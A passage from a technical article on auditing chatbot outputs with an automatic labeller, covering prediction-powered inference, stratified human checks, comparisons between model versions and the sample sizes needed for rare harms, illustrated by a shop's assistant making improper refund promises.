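In Feng's experiments too, PPI methods usually certified more good models than the test based on error rates. Feng and colleagues accept certifying fewer good models because their method shows an auditor what is wrong with a labeller and how good a replacement would have to be. An auditor can get both benefits by using PPI++ for the result and reporting the error rates separately.

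The shop could also use a second labeller and count a promise only when both mark it. If their mistakes were independent, the combined true positive rate would fall to 72% and the false positive rate to 0.25%. PPI++ would then save about 61% of the human labels instead of about 20%. Labellers tend to share mistakes, so the real saving would be smaller. Still, a stricter labeller can be better for a rare behaviour even if it misses more cases.

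### Letting the labeller choose what people check

People get more out of their time if the labeller first sorts the outputs. The shop's labeller marks 6.6% of them, and about 26% of those contain an improper promise. Among the unmarked 93.4%, only about 0.32% do. If staff check a random sample from each group, the overall rate is

6.6% × 26% + 93.4% × 0.32% ≈ 2%

If the staff check 140 marked and 260 unmarked outputs, the standard error falls from 0.63 points, for PPI++ with 400 random outputs, to about 0.41. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* similarly recommends adapting the choice of human-labelled outputs to shorten the confidence interval.

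This method does not assume error rates, because people measure how often the labeller is right in each group. It is weakest on the unmarked outputs, where the sample of 260 would contain about one missed promise on average, and often none. An auditor who finds none must still allow for a rate of up to about 1.2% in that group, so cutting the unmarked sample too far would save work but leave too much uncertainty about missed promises.

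### Comparing two versions

A margin claim is much more demanding, because the labeller's errors may differ between the versions. Fiedler derives the error that results from applying one version's error rates to the other:

false change = [true rate × difference in TPR + (1 − true rate) × difference in FPR] / (TPR − FPR)

The denominator uses the error rates that the auditor applies to both versions. For the shop, the denominator is 0.80 and the true rate is 2%. If the two false positive rates differed by 0.8 points, they would produce a false change of about 1 point, which is as large as the margin. The true positive rates would have to differ by 40 points to have the same effect.

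Ruling out such a small difference takes a lot of labelling. To measure one false positive rate of 5% to within 0.8 points, with 95% confidence, people would have to label about 2,850 outputs that contain no improper promise. Measuring the difference between the two versions' rates that precisely would take about 5,700 such outputs from each version, and would still leave no room for any other error. Keeping the possible false change to half the margin would take about 22,800 per version.

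If people labelled random outputs from both versions without the automatic labeller, about 2,420 outputs per version would be enough to support the margin claim. Checking whether the labeller is fair to both versions would therefore take more than twice as much human labelling as not using it at all.

A smaller check that finds no significant difference in the labeller's accuracy between models is not enough, as Fiedler's test on mathematics questions shows. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B were almost equally accurate, at 73.8% and 73.5%. The labeller's Youden's index was 0.40 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen, which was not a significant difference. Yet correcting both models' scores with the labeller's error rates for Qwen put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The formula explains about 5.4 points of this error.

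One of the shop's two better options is to let the labeller sort 10,000 outputs from each version and have people check some of the marked and unmarked ones. In theory, about 870 checks per version would support the margin claim, whether or not the labeller treats the versions alike. Only about two of those 870 outputs would be promises that the labeller had missed, so a careful auditor would check more.

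The auditor could instead look only at refund messages. If improper promises still occur only there, a rise of 1 point overall is a rise of 10 points among refund replies. People could rule out a rise that large by labelling about 200 refund replies from each version by hand. The auditor would still need to check a sample of the other replies, because the calculation holds only if they contain no improper promises.

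Human mistakes limit all of these methods. If staff wrongly marked 1% of harmless outputs as harmful, a true rate of 2% would appear as about 3%. If they made this mistake more often for one version, they could create a false change as easily as the labeller could, so they also need to see the outputs shuffled and without version names.

### Rare and serious harms

For some behaviours the shop would want a ceiling far below 5%, such as 0.1% for replies that reveal another customer's address. Correcting for the labeller's error rates is impractical at that level. With a true positive rate of 85% and a false positive rate of 5%, the labeller would mark 5.00% of outputs if the behaviour never occurred and 5.08% if it occurred at the ceiling. People would have to label about 200,000 outputs to measure the false positive rate precisely enough to distinguish the two cases.

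It is far easier to have people check every output the labeller marks. False positives then cost time but no longer affect the result. If people read *n* random outputs and find no case, the true rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, by the same arithmetic that set the number of prompts. When a labeller selects the outputs for people to check, some cases may slip past it, and the limit becomes

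3 / (*n* × TPR)

With a true positive rate of 85%, the shop would need about 3,530 outputs to support a ceiling of 0.1%. The labeller would mark about 180 of them, and people would have to confirm that none reveals an address. If they found one real case, the 3 in the formula would become 4.7, and the shop would need about 5,580 outputs.

The formula depends on the true positive rate, which is hard to measure for such a rare behaviour. If the labeller has caught seven of eight known cases, its true positive rate could be as low as about one half, and the shop would need 6,000 outputs instead of 3,530. As with planted differences, the labeller must catch 29 cases out of 29 to show that the rate is at least 90%. If the behaviour occurred in 0.1% of outputs, finding 29 real cases would take a random sample of about 29,000. The auditor will probably have to write examples or plant them, and these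 may be easier to spot than real ones.

Comparing rare behaviours between versions is even harder. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan calculates that it takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model to distinguish a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9%. With the shop's labeller and no human checks, it would take about 51,000 from each, even if the labeller's error rates were the same for both versions. Paraphrased questions increase the number further because their answers tend to be similar, which multiplied the variance in Kaplan's data by up to three. For a serious harm this rare, a ceiling on the new version's rate is usually a more realistic claim than a margin between the two versions.

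### Requirements by type of claim

These requirements cover only behaviours already on the auditor's list.

| Claim | Labelling accuracy | Outputs | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 25% (true rate 15%) | 90% TPR and 5% FPR are good enough to help | 10,000 | About 60, or 100 without a labeller |
| Below 30% of refund replies (true rate 20%) | 85% TPR and 5% FPR help, if they hold for refund replies | 10,000 refund replies | About 85, or 120 without a labeller |
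| Below 5% of all replies (true rate 2%) | With 90% TPR, an FPR of about 0.5% by Feng's condition, or 1.9% at this sample size | 250, without a labeller | About 250 |
| Rise of less than 1 point (2% in both versions), using shared error rates | FPRs that differ by well under 0.8 points | About 12,000 per version | More than 5,700 per version |
| The same claim, with people checking marked and unmarked outputs | No fixed minimum; 85% TPR and 5% FPR assumed | 10,000 per version | At least 870 per version, or 2,420 without a labeller |
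| Rise of less than 10 points among refund replies (20% in both versions) | No labeller needed | 200 refund replies per version | About 200 per version |
| Below 0.1%, with no case found | 85% TPR; people check everything marked | About 3,530 | About 180, plus known cases to measure the TPR |
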